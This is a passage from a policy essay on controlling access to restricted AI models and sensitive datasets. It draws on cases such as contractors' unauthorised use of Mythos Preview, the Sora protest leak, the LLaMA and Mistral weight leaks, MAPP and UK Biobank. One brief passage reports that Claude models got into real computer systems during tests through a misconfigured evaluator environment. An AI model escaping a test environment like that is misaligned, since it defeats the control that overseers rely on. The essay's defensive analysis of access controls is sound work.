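A provider could also ask for another touch of the hardware key before especially risky requests. The account holder would then have to stay nearby, and might wonder what the student was doing. But frequent prompts interrupt honest work, and there may be nobody around to touch the key when a program runs overnight. Programs usually rely on API keys, which people can copy as easily as any other text. If a person signs in with a hardware key and then creates an unrestricted API key, much of the hardware key's protection is lost.

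Losing a hardware key can lock a user out of their account. An OpenAI user who has lost every sign-in method needs a saved recovery key and must wait 48 hours to regain access. Without a recovery key, they may lose the account permanently, because support staff can't bypass the protection. These rules are reasonable for a model that can write working exploits, but for a $1,000 research grant, the risk of locking out a doctoral student before a deadline is probably greater than the risk that a labmate borrows the account.

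### Leaked and stolen access

In May 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an employee of the AI company xAI had published an API key on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The key gave access to dozens of private models, some apparently built to work with internal data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed keys, had warned the employee on 2 March. The key still worked 59 days later, on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly.

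The employee wasn't lending the key, and its exposure doesn't prove that a stranger used it. But the key's design made the mistake much more serious. A key for one project would have exposed far fewer models, and a 30-day expiry would have ended the exposure by 1 April unless someone renewed the key. The warning also reached only one person, who didn't get the key cancelled. Providers should send such warnings to both the key's owner and someone who can cancel it without the owner's help.

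Criminals can steal such keys to run AI models at someone else's expense, a practice called "LLMjacking". The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026) describes victims who faced "hundreds of thousands in fraudulent cloud bills" and underground markets for language model credentials. A spending limit is one of the best defences against this, since the thief usually wants a lot of computing and the victim pays for it.

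Lending a key to a colleague is very different from having it stolen, but it makes theft more likely. Suppose each computer that stores a key has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. If five computers store the key, the yearly risk rises to 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. The lender may be right to trust the colleagues' honesty, but does not know how well they look after their laptops.

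A provider should treat stolen keys and shared access differently when it can tell them apart. It should cancel a stolen key at once, because the thief won't answer questions and the owner wants the misuse stopped. If a labmate has borrowed access to a low-risk model, the provider can ask who is using it and move that person to their own account before closing the shared one. Cutting off access abruptly could ruin an experiment and would lead the lab to hide future sharing more carefully.

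The provider often can't tell at first whether a credential was stolen or shared among colleagues, although a sudden large bill suggests theft. If the model has dangerous capabilities, the provider should suspend the credential either way and then ask the lab what happened. It can limit the harm to an honest lab by replying within hours and restoring access person by person, starting with those it has already vetted.

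## Giving access through contractors and partner companies

It is harder to find out who used a borrowed login when companies hire other companies than in a university lab, where the provider can ask the professor. Suppose a provider approves a bank to use a restricted model to check its own software. The bank's head of security chooses 30 employees and also hires a testing firm. The testing firm is short of staff, so it brings in two freelancers and gives them a login.

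The provider checked the bank, the bank checked the testing firm, and the testing firm had worked with the freelancers before. But the provider has never heard of the freelancers, and doesn't know what anyone told them about the rules or when their work ends. If one of them keeps the login after the job, only the testing firm is likely to notice, and it has made no commitments to the provider.

The bank may well have had permission to bring in a contractor, and the provider usually can't see at which step somebody exceeded their authority.

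Access also passes through a provider's own suppliers. AI developers pay outside companies to label data, rate answers and look for faults in models, including models the public can't use yet. A provider can vet its customers carefully but still leave these companies to vet their own workers.

### The Mythos Preview incident

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to the defenders in Project Glasswing. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous source familiar with the matter. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s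 restricted Mythos AI model*.

According to a longer excerpt of the article on Slashdot, a technology news forum, the group met in a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. One member had permission to use some Anthropic models through contract work evaluating them. The group found Mythos Preview by combining this person's access with other information, some of it from a breach at another company.

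Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to play with new models and didn't want to cause damage. According to the source, they had Mythos Preview build simple websites and avoided cybersecurity tasks, hoping Anthropic wouldn't notice the group. The source also said they could use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic confirmed much less at the time. On 22 April it told PYMNTS (*Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*) that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its vendors or affected its own systems. The claims about the group's motives and the harmless websites therefore rested on Bloomberg's source. The wording of Bloomberg's article suggests that this source was the contractor, who would have had good reason to make the group look harmless. The live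 demonstration is strong evidence that the group had access, but it doesn't show what they had asked the model before.

### What Anthropic disclosed in August

Anthropic gave more detail in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outside tip in April led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling vendors who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and had used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, the contractors worked through the vendor environment rather than the API that ordinary customers use.

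This is probably the incident that Bloomberg reported, but the match is an inference.

| | Bloomberg's source, April 2026 | Anthropic's disclosure, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the model | A handful of forum members, one with access through contract work | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| Where | A vendor's environment, according to Anthropic's reply | A vendor's environment |
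| How they reached it | The contractor's access, plus an informed guess | A flaw in a data-collection platform, which gave them a key |
| How long | From 7 April until at least 21 April | About two weeks for Mythos Preview, several weeks for the route as a whole |
| Other models | Several unreleased ones | Models outside the contractors' assigned work |

The two accounts match well on place and dates but differ in their descriptions of the people and the method, though both could be partial accounts of the same events. If they are, Anthropic has confirmed that people used Mythos Preview without approval and roughly how long they had access, but the claim that they only built websites still depends on Bloomberg's source.

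It now seems doubtful that the Mythos leak happened because too many people at partner companies had access, since neither account of the incident involves a Glasswing partner. Anthropic could have admitted half as many partners and the contractors would still have reached the model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the early explanation of David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, who argued that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. He is right about large programmes in general. He also concluded that China must already have breached Mythos, but that was a guess.

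### Fifty thousand people the provider had not vetted

The same Risk Report contains stronger evidence about delegated vetting. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where outside workers, vetted by the vendors rather than by Anthropic, give feedback on its models. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

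Anthropic has since concluded that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it plans for, and that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of those vendors. Anthropic also couldn't rely on logs to find misuse, because the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught.

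Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Most conversations were short, which makes serious help with a weapon less likely.

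The gap probably did little harm, but Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, published while the filters were still off, did not consider these platforms as a source of risk. A provider that leaves vetting to its vendors may overlook what the vendors' workers can do.

### The artists who opened Sora to the public

If Bloomberg's source is right, the people who used Mythos Preview did so out of curiosity. Testers may also share access because they are angry with the provider.

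In November 2024 OpenAI was letting some artists, designers and filmmakers use Sora, its unreleased video generator, in return for feedback. On 26 November a group of them shared access publicly to protest what they considered exploitation, according to *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024). They set up a page on Hugging Face where anyone could generate ten-second clips. The group included at least two members of the early-access programme, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI's Sora may have been leaked by a group of early testers*.

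In an open letter, the artists complained that hundreds of people were testing the product and finding bugs without pay for a company valued at $150 billion. They wrote that OpenAI had promised to treat them as creative partners but was using them for "art washing", to persuade the public that Sora was good for artists. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve any clip before they shared it widely, and that only a selected few would get to screen their work. ForkLog reports that they did not object to AI in art as such. More than 600 artists signed the letter, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists*, but a signature doesn't show that someone had access to Sora or helped to share it.

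Videomaker's *OpenAI Sora video generator leaked by unhappy testers* reports that the page worked for about three hours before OpenAI shut off Sora for all the artists. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary, with no obligation to use the tool or give feedback, and that artists only had to use it responsibly and keep confidential details to themselves. OpenAI added that hundreds of artists had helped it choose new features and safeguards.

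That reply deals with whether OpenAI forced anyone to work, but the artists' complaint was mostly that the exchange was unfair. People can volunteer for something and resent it once they see how it works. Their grievance doesn't excuse giving strangers access to an unreleased model, but a provider that wants to prevent this should take such complaints seriously. Stricter identity checks would do little to stop people who, like these artists, want the public to know what they did.

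OpenAI could have answered two of the complaints by paying testers and letting them publish critical opinions. It could also have limited how many clips each tester could make in a day, so that a public page would soon use up its allowance. It could at least end the access quickly because the artists never held Sora's weights, unlike the employee of a Mistral customer who leaked one of Mistral's models in 2024. But it cut off everyone in the programme, including artists who had kept to the rules.

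### Microsoft's advance warnings

Software companies have had this problem for much longer. In 2008 Microsoft started the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives security firms details of flaws in its products before it publishes the fixes. An antivirus company can then protect its customers from the day a flaw becomes public. Firms sign a non-disclosure agreement and typically get the details two weeks before Microsoft's monthly security update, according to The Register's account in Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code*. If a firm leaks the details, attackers can use the flaws before customers have a fix.

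The clearest case came in 2012, when Microsoft held a company from China responsible for a leak of secret details about a serious flaw in Windows, according to TecnetOne's *Microsoft Tightens Security After SharePoint Attacks Linked to China*. Microsoft removed the company from the programme, according to TMCnet's *Microsoft Probes Potential MAPP Leak Following SharePoint Breaches*. TecnetOne also describes a suspected leak in 2021, during attacks on Exchange, Microsoft's email server software.

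A leak is also unproved in the 2025 case. In July, hackers broke into organisations that ran their own copies of SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft attributed the attacks to three groups based in China. The attackers had begun probing servers on 7 July, hours after some MAPP members received details of the flaws, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*. Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked them.

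The timing is suspicious, but there are other explanations. A Vietnamese researcher had demonstrated the main flaw at a hacking contest in May, so people outside Microsoft knew about it for weeks before the attacks. The attackers could also have found it themselves. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* notes that Microsoft's first fix was incomplete, which helps explain why break-ins continued after it, whatever the attackers knew beforehand.

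Microsoft restricted the programme anyway. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported in August that the limits applied to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, which would include China. According to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025), firms there now get a general written description of a flaw instead of proof-of-concept code, which shows how to exploit it. The title of *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a policy brief from the Washington think tank FDD, therefore overstates the change.

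Microsoft's rule doesn't depend on proving who leaked. A company may intend to keep its agreement with Microsoft and still have to tell its government about a flaw, and Microsoft has no agreement with that government. But the rule also deprives honest firms of useful information and may delay protection for their customers. A written description is a reasonable compromise, but it will protect less as AI models get better at turning small clues into working exploits.

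### Controls along the chain

A provider should know the name of everyone who uses a restricted model, including people who work for a partner's contractors. In the bank example, the testing firm would have to name the two freelancers before they got accounts, and the bank would have to confirm that it wanted them. A simple form is enough. If each addition required a new contract, the testing firm would probably go back to lending logins.

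An AI company can know which organisation has access to its model without knowing which people use it. In early June 2026, Anthropic gave the South Korean phone company SK Telecom access to Mythos through Glasswing. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that the White House soon asked Anthropic to withdraw this access because of the company's alleged ties to China, which SK Telecom denies. Anthropic complied at once, which was straightforward because it had approved the company by name.

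On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, wherever they were. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Sorting users by nationality while protecting their privacy would have been difficult, as Wired explains in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*. Trusted partners got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and the government lifted the controls four days later, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

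A list of users might have let some Mythos partners keep working, if they could quickly confirm which listed users the order covered. It would not have helped with Fable 5, which was open to the public. Nationality is sensitive, though, so a partner should hold that information itself and use it only when the law requires.

The government also had trouble with delegated approval. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*, two anonymous White House officials told the Washington Post that Anthropic had submitted 111 organisations for approval and later added 50 without promptly saying so. The officials were in a dispute with Anthropic, so their account calls for some caution.

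Vendors also need separate environments. In both accounts of the Mythos incident, people with legitimate access to some models reached others without permission. A contractor who rates a chatbot's answers should work in an environment that contains only the models needed for that job, and the provider should check permission for each model separately. Keeping a model's location secret is not enough, because somebody may guess it.

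A separate environment limits access only if it is configured correctly. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company disclosed three incidents in July 2026 in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests because an outside evaluator's environment was misconfigured. Anthropic had also depended on a partner's setup in April, though that incident involved people getting in rather than a model getting out. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic has since announced new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. For the most dangerous models, a provider should probably run the test environment itself.

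Staged disclosure limits what each partner can leak. Microsoft gives some firms a description of a flaw and others the code, and a provider could divide access to a model similarly. Most organisations threatened by a software flaw need the fix but not the model that found it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and everyone who updates the browser benefits without needing an account. A provider could therefore start with the maintainers of widely used software, send findings to the companies that depend on it, and give those companies the model only if they have code of their own to check.

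The provider should also monitor use itself, since a partner sees only its own users. Looking for dangerous requests isn't enough. If Bloomberg's source is right, the group deliberately avoided them, and a request for a simple website would not trigger any filter. But that request is odd for a model reserved for security work, and a provider that compared each user's requests with their approved task might have questioned it. This comparison works less well for evaluators, whose job can involve asking for almost anything.

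A provider can compare requests over time only if it keeps them. In June Anthropic began retaining prompts and answers for 30 days for its Mythos-class models, even for customers who had negotiated zero data retention, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic said it had caught several attacks involving compromised accounts or keys only by looking across many requests, according to rud.is. A bank that sends confidential code has good reason to dislike having its requests retained. In September Anthropic introduced a system that combines automated monitoring with zero data retention, according to Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. That should reassure such customers, though without stored requests it is presumably harder to link suspicious ones made weeks apart.

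Finally, every company in the chain should have to report misuse and require the companies it hires to do the same, but reports can get lost on the way up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employee at the testing firm who notices the freelancers sharing a login tells a manager 80% of the time. The firm passes 80% of those reports to the bank, and the bank passes 80% of what it receives to the provider. The provider then learns of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or roughly half, of the cases. If the employee can write directly to the provider, it learns of about 80%.

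A direct reporting address would also help people outside the contracting chain. Anthropic learned of its contractors' access from an outside tip, and UK Biobank learned of the Xianyu listings from an anonymous email. A provider should publish the address and promise not to punish workers who use it to report their employer.

### Fewer partners, fewer defenders

A provider could avoid many of these problems by admitting fewer companies and forbidding them to use contractors, but then fewer defenders would have the model. In April 2026, some US government agencies were still waiting for Mythos Preview while the White House and Anthropic discussed terms, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Lindner, who thought a leak was inevitable, also warned that defenders who don't use AI will have no chance of keeping up with attackers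 who do.

About 100 cybersecurity professionals asked the government to lift the June controls, arguing that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", Tom's Hardware reports. If so, attackers could use other models while approved defenders had no access to Mythos-class ones. The argument was weaker for Mythos Preview in April because it was ahead of other models in developing exploits.

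Forbidding contractors from using the models would be hardest on small organisations. A large bank has its own security staff, while a rural water company may rely entirely on an outside firm. It would be better to let that firm apply for named accounts tied to the water company's project, so that the provider knows who is doing the work.

Providers can cut access among their own suppliers with much less harm to defenders. Some outside testers need a restricted model, but most people who label data or rate answers don't. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview off the platform its data-labelling contractors used, no Glasswing partner would have lost access to the model.

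## Sending copies of model weights and data

Anthropic and OpenAI could end the unapproved use of Mythos Preview and Sora on the same day because the models ran on computers the companies controlled. If the contractors or the artists had held the weights, closing their accounts would not have stopped them from using the models.

Safeguards added later don't reach existing copies either. When Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology filters in August, it could change them for every user without asking anyone to install anything. A lab that downloads a model in March still has the March version in December, including any faults the provider has since corrected. Similarly, if someone withdraws from a health study, the researchers can delete that person's record from their own servers, but they must rely on everyone who received the data to delete it too.

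The risk also continues after the project ends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,500 institutions each have an independent 0.01% chance per year of leaking a file. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.9999^1500, or about 14%. If the institutions have logins that expire after a year, the risk ends then. If they keep copies for ten years, the chance of at least one leak over that period is 1 − 0.9999^15000, or about 78%. A single leak is enough to spread the file, because everyone who downloads it can pass it on.

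### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and invited researchers to apply for the weights. To prevent misuse, it promised to grant access "on a case-by-case basis", according to a Guardian article preserved by News Sniffer. Critics accused it of favouring Western applicants.

A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the models. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get round its approval process but defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

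Shawn Presser, a developer who posts as shawwn (2023), helped spread the leaked files and published the transcript of his 6 March interview with The Verge about how he did it. He said he had started downloading the files when he noticed that they included a working link to Meta's own server, apparently the one Meta had sent to the leaker. He publicised the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes copying the models to another hosting service and publicised that instead.

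Meta could cancel its link, as it could have cancelled a login, but by then doing so would have made no difference. Meta also sent takedown requests to websites, which can remove a public copy but not the copies people have already saved.

Presser's account is good evidence of what he did, though he was proud of it and had reason to present it favorably. His other claims are less reliable. He inferred from the link that the leaker was an approved applicant and not a Meta employee, and guessed that Meta could identify the person by checking the link against its records. He also assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the models through him, but the only figure he gave was more than 140,000 views of his announcement.

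### What people feared and what they saw

Experts expected the leak to cause harm. CyberScoop reported that people could easily use LLaMA for spam or disinformation, while more dangerous uses would take a fair amount of skill. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried less about any particular misuse than about undiscovered capabilities. He argued that the more widely such models spread, the more likely someone was to find a dangerous capability.

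On 6 June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the risk of LLaMA being used for fraud, malware, harassment and privacy violations (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They complained that LLaMA would write a message pretending to be someone's son and begging for money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

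The senators could cite only two actual cases involving LLaMA. Somebody had used it to create profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, and Stanford had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot built on LLaMA, after it gave incorrect and troubling answers. Stanford may not have used the leaked weights, since a university lab could have got them from Meta.

After three months, the known harm was small compared with the predictions. This is weak evidence that the leak was harmless, because nobody can monitor private copies or tell which model wrote a fraudulent email. Presser predicted that the benefits of such technology would outweigh the harms by at least ten to one, but nobody has the data to check that.

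The leak also made the restriction unfair. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution argued that it had left LLaMA in the worst possible position, still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. A careful university would have told its researchers to wait for Meta's approval, while people who ignored the rules could start using the model at once.

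The senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, what takedown notices it had sent, and whether it had considered offering an API or a restricted workspace on its own computers. They accepted the main arguments for open models, but they thought Meta should have expected the leak and assessed the risk beforehand.

Meta moved towards open release instead. In July 2023 it published the weights of Llama 2 and allowed most companies to use them commercially, and a year later it did the same with the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. In Sequoia Capital's *Meta’s Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*, one of the managers responsible for Llama recommends open models to startup founders because open models give founders more control. The senators had already noted that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to the company's commercial success. The leak may have made the decision easier,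 but business strategy was probably a bigger reason for it.

### A marked copy from Mistral

In late January 2024 a model called "miqu-1-70b" appeared on Hugging Face, and users suspected that it came from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed this. VentureBeat reported that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a watermarked, quantised copy of an old model.

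Quantising a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it takes up less space. For example, a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 35 at four bits. The smaller version is usually a little less accurate, but it runs on cheaper computers, so more people can use it if it leaks.

Mensch left a comment suggesting that the person who posted the model might consider crediting Mistral, but he didn't ask Hugging Face to remove it. The leak was less of a threat to Mistral because the company had built the model from Llama 2, which was already public, and had made progress since. The leak still gave away something of value. In some tests the leaked model beat Mistral Medium, which the company had not released openly, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

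A watermark in a model file is a hidden pattern that shows where the copy came from. In one common approach, the provider slightly changes some of the model's weights, in a different pattern for each recipient, without noticeably affecting its answers. The provider keeps a secret record of each recipient's pattern. If a copy turns up in public, the provider reads its pattern and looks up who received it.

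The risk of accusing the wrong customer by coincidence can be very small. If each pattern has 40 marks with two possible values each, a model without a watermark would match any particular pattern with a probability of 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. Even if the provider compares the model with the patterns of 1,500 recipients, the chance of any false match is about one in 730 million. In practice, quantising or further training can blur some marks, so the provider needs more than 40 and should accept a nearly complete match.

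A watermark can't stop anyone from using the model. Within days of the Mistral leak, somebody posted a version converted back to the more precise format. A watermark also identifies the customer whose copy leaked but not the person who leaked it. If 50 employees could open the folder containing the model, the customer still has to find out which of them leaked it, or whether an outsider stole it. Mensch did not explain how Mistral's watermark worked or whether it had led the company to the employee.

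Watermarks are probably most useful before a leak, because an employee who knows a copy is traceable may hesitate to post it. They can also spare innocent users, because a provider that can trace a leaked copy to one customer can cut off that customer and keep serving the others.

### UK Biobank's downloads

UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012 and sent them copies of its data for twelve years. UK Biobank says downloading was the only practical way to share data on that scale in 2012. Each institution signed an agreement to keep the data secure and delete them at the end of the project. Researchers on more than 4,000 projects had received downloads by mid-2024, when UK Biobank made its hosted platform the default.

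UK Biobank's Oversight Committee reported in June 2026 that around 1,500 institutions had been allowed to download data before the change. About 700 of them had expired agreements but had not confirmed that they had deleted their data. Another 200 or so had exemptions that let them keep using downloads, typically until the end of 2026. Some 1,200 older projects still held data legitimately in April, and the last of these will end by April 2027.

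Some of the 700 institutions that didn't confirm deletion presumably deleted the data but never filled in the form, perhaps because the investigator had retired. UK Biobank can't tell these institutions from the ones that still have a copy on an old server.

Many of the known exposures happened by accident. Scientific journals often ask researchers to publish their code so that others can check the analysis. A researcher uploads the project folder to GitHub and forgets that it also contains participants' records. UK Biobank warned about this in *Use of 3rd party code-sharing repositories (e.g. GitHub)* (October 2022), but the problem grew during 2025. UK Biobank now trains researchers, scans for misplaced data every day and penalises people who expose data. It has suspended a major US university because one researcher there was careless.

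The person responsible can be hard to find. In a House of Lords debate in April 2026, Lord Tarassenko pointed out that researchers may move to another institution while the data stay on their GitHub accounts (Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026)). A letter to the old institution then reaches people who can't delete the data.

As of April 2026, UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal takedown notices over data on GitHub, according to Rocher and Morley's *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, which takes the figure from a Guardian investigation published in March. One exposed file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 participants.

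There have probably been more exposures than notices. The privacy campaign group medConfidential says in *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026) that UK Biobank sends a legal notice only when it has failed to identify or reach the researcher. If so, the count leaves out every researcher who removed the data when asked. It also leaves out any copies that nobody has found.

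Takedowns can also affect people who did nothing wrong. In 2026 Anthropic asked GitHub to remove leaked source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. The notice named nearly 100 copies, but Ars Technica reported that GitHub took down a network of about 8,100, including many legitimate copies of Anthropic's public code. GitHub later restored the legitimate copies, but the leaked code remained hard to contain.

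People disagree about how much harm the UK Biobank exposures could do. The files contain no names or addresses, and UK Biobank knows of no participant who has been identified without cooperating. Rocher and Morley reply that a combination of ordinary facts often fits only one person. The Guardian found a cooperating participant's record from two easily known facts. The test doesn't show that a stranger has ever done this, but a relative or an employer might know two such facts. Participants also can't change their medical histories as they could change a leaked password.

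### Hosted use

Hosted use almost completely prevents accidental uploads to GitHub, because researchers don't have the data files to upload. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called UK Biobank's move to its platform the most important change. But unless somebody checks what leaves the platform, hosted use doesn't stop people who are determined to get data out, as the listings on Xianyu showed.

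Nearly 5,000 researchers use the platform each month, and UK Biobank estimates that checking their files by hand would take around 80 full-time staff, or one for about every 60 researchers. UK Biobank therefore wants software to do most of the checking.

Some research is also harder on a hosted platform. Researchers who analyse medical images objected to the move in 2024 because the platform lacked the tools they needed, and UK Biobank responded by creating the download exemptions. By July 2026 it had stopped taking new exemption requests, according to *Will we still be able to request an exemption to download data?* (2026). When it closed the platform in April, everyone who depended on it had to stop, while groups with valid downloads could presumably carry on. Having a copy that the provider can't switch off protects researchers from such interruptions, though it also creates a risk for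 the provider.

Platforms that host health data face a further problem when researchers use the data to train AI. The Oversight Committee warned that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce some of them. A researcher who takes the trained weights off the platform may therefore be taking some of the data too. Checking a file of weights for medical records is much harder than checking a table of results, so a cautious host may refuse to release the model. That would make it harder for others to test the work or use it in hospitals.

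### A secure computing room

A provider that wants outsiders to study a model's internals could keep the weights in a secure computing room. Researchers could inspect the weights, change them and run experiments there on machines without an internet connection. They could take out only results that staff had checked.

The size of model files makes this easier to enforce. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. At the speed Presser reported for Meta's server, anyone could have downloaded it in about ten minutes. If a room releases no more than one gigabyte a day, copying the same file out would take 130 days. Even a version quantised to a quarter of the size would take more than a month, which gives staff time to notice.

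A limit on file size does little to stop people from sending health data. A table with 20 bytes of information on each of 500,000 people is only 10 megabytes, so somebody has to look at what the file contains.

The main drawback for researchers is inconvenience. They may have to travel, book time and wait for staff to check their results. They can't easily use their own computing cluster or bring in confidential data from elsewhere, and foreign researchers may struggle to get there. A room like this suits a two-week study of whether a dangerous model's safeguards can be removed, but it would be a poor place for a three-year project to develop a new method that depends on trying hundreds of small changes.

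### Copies marked for each recipient

Some researchers need a copy on their own machines. The provider can mark each recipient's copy differently with little effect on their work. Two labs with differently marked copies might get slightly different results, so they should record which copy they used. The provider should also keep an unmarked version to settle disputes.

Data can also carry marks. UK Biobank, for example, gives each project its own set of coded identifiers. As with model weights, these marks help only after a leak. Separate identifiers make it harder for projects to combine their data, but this isn't a problem for most research.

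Marking a file deters deliberate leaks more than careless ones, because someone who uploads a project folder by accident hasn't weighed the risk of being caught. But a mark can help the provider find a careless researcher quickly and ask for the file's removal before others copy it.

### Deletion certificates and audits

When a project ends, the provider can require a signed statement that the recipient has deleted every copy. Under UK Biobank's *Confirming data destruction in AMS*, the principal investigator or lead collaborator checks a list of places where data might be, including laptops, email, cloud storage and backups. For each place that held data, they state how they deleted it. They must not sign while any copy remains, and they should keep a record in case of an audit.

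The investigator may not know what a former student saved at home. A deletion form from ELIXIR Luxembourg (2025), which hosts research data, therefore calls for a review of personal devices used by staff and students. In one University of Sheffield department, the storage team deletes the project folder, and information governance staff then ask the researchers whether any other copies exist. The governance staff keep the emails as evidence and sign the certificate. This is better than relying on one person, but it still depends on what the researchers remember and admit.

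UK Biobank can now press for the missing certificates by withholding access to its reopened platform. If an investigator hasn't confirmed deletion, UK Biobank asks the institution's lead to resolve the matter. But an institution whose researchers are all waiting for access has a stronger incentive to sign quickly than to search the backups carefully.

That is why the Oversight Committee wants audits as well. Suppose 5% of the 700 institutions, or 35, still have data when they sign. If UK Biobank inspects 50 at random and always finds the data where they exist, it has about a 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, chance of catching at least one. On average it would find only two or three of the 35. A random audit can show whether certificates are reliable, but it would miss most of the old copies. To remove more of them, UK Biobank should concentrate on institutions where data have already appeared online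 or the investigator has left.

Deleting copies makes old results harder to check. If someone questions a paper five years later, its authors may no longer have the data they used. A provider can reduce this problem by keeping dated versions on its own platform and letting the authors and their critics access them. Without such an archive, a researcher has a defensible reason to keep a copy against the rules.

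### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind now sends out copies of AlphaFold 3, but when it published the model in May 2024, it offered predictions through a website and did not release the code. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues protested in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, pointing out that researchers had extended the open code of AlphaFold 2 to design proteins and to predict how proteins fit together. Researchers can't do that kind of work with a website that only returns predictions.

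In November 2024 Google DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 3 and began giving the weights to academics who fill in a request form. The terms restrict passing the weights on, and even academics can't use them for commercial projects. A researcher with a copy can run the model on a university cluster, combine it with other software and repeat an analysis later with the same version.

Meta had a similar arrangement for LLaMA. In both cases the provider checks an applicant and then sends a file that the applicant can copy. The form keeps out unqualified people who apply honestly, but it can't prevent an approved academic from posting the weights. A watermark would help Google DeepMind trace such a leak without making research harder. Annual deletion certificates would probably cause more trouble than they prevent, because researchers need the model for years and most have little reason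 to leak it.

A leak of AlphaFold 3 would probably hurt Google's business more than public safety, since anyone can get predictions from the website. Sending copies is therefore reasonable, and the benefit to academic research is large. Mythos Preview was a different case in April 2026, because attackers couldn't get its capabilities elsewhere. A provider should send out weights only if it could accept finding them on a public website a week later, as happened to Meta.

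## Transferring access when people join, leave or take over

Many projects outlast some of the people on them, and access can change hands without anyone deciding that it should. This can happen when a student graduates, a postdoc moves away with a key still on a laptop, a principal investigator hands over a project, or a volunteer takes over a code repository.

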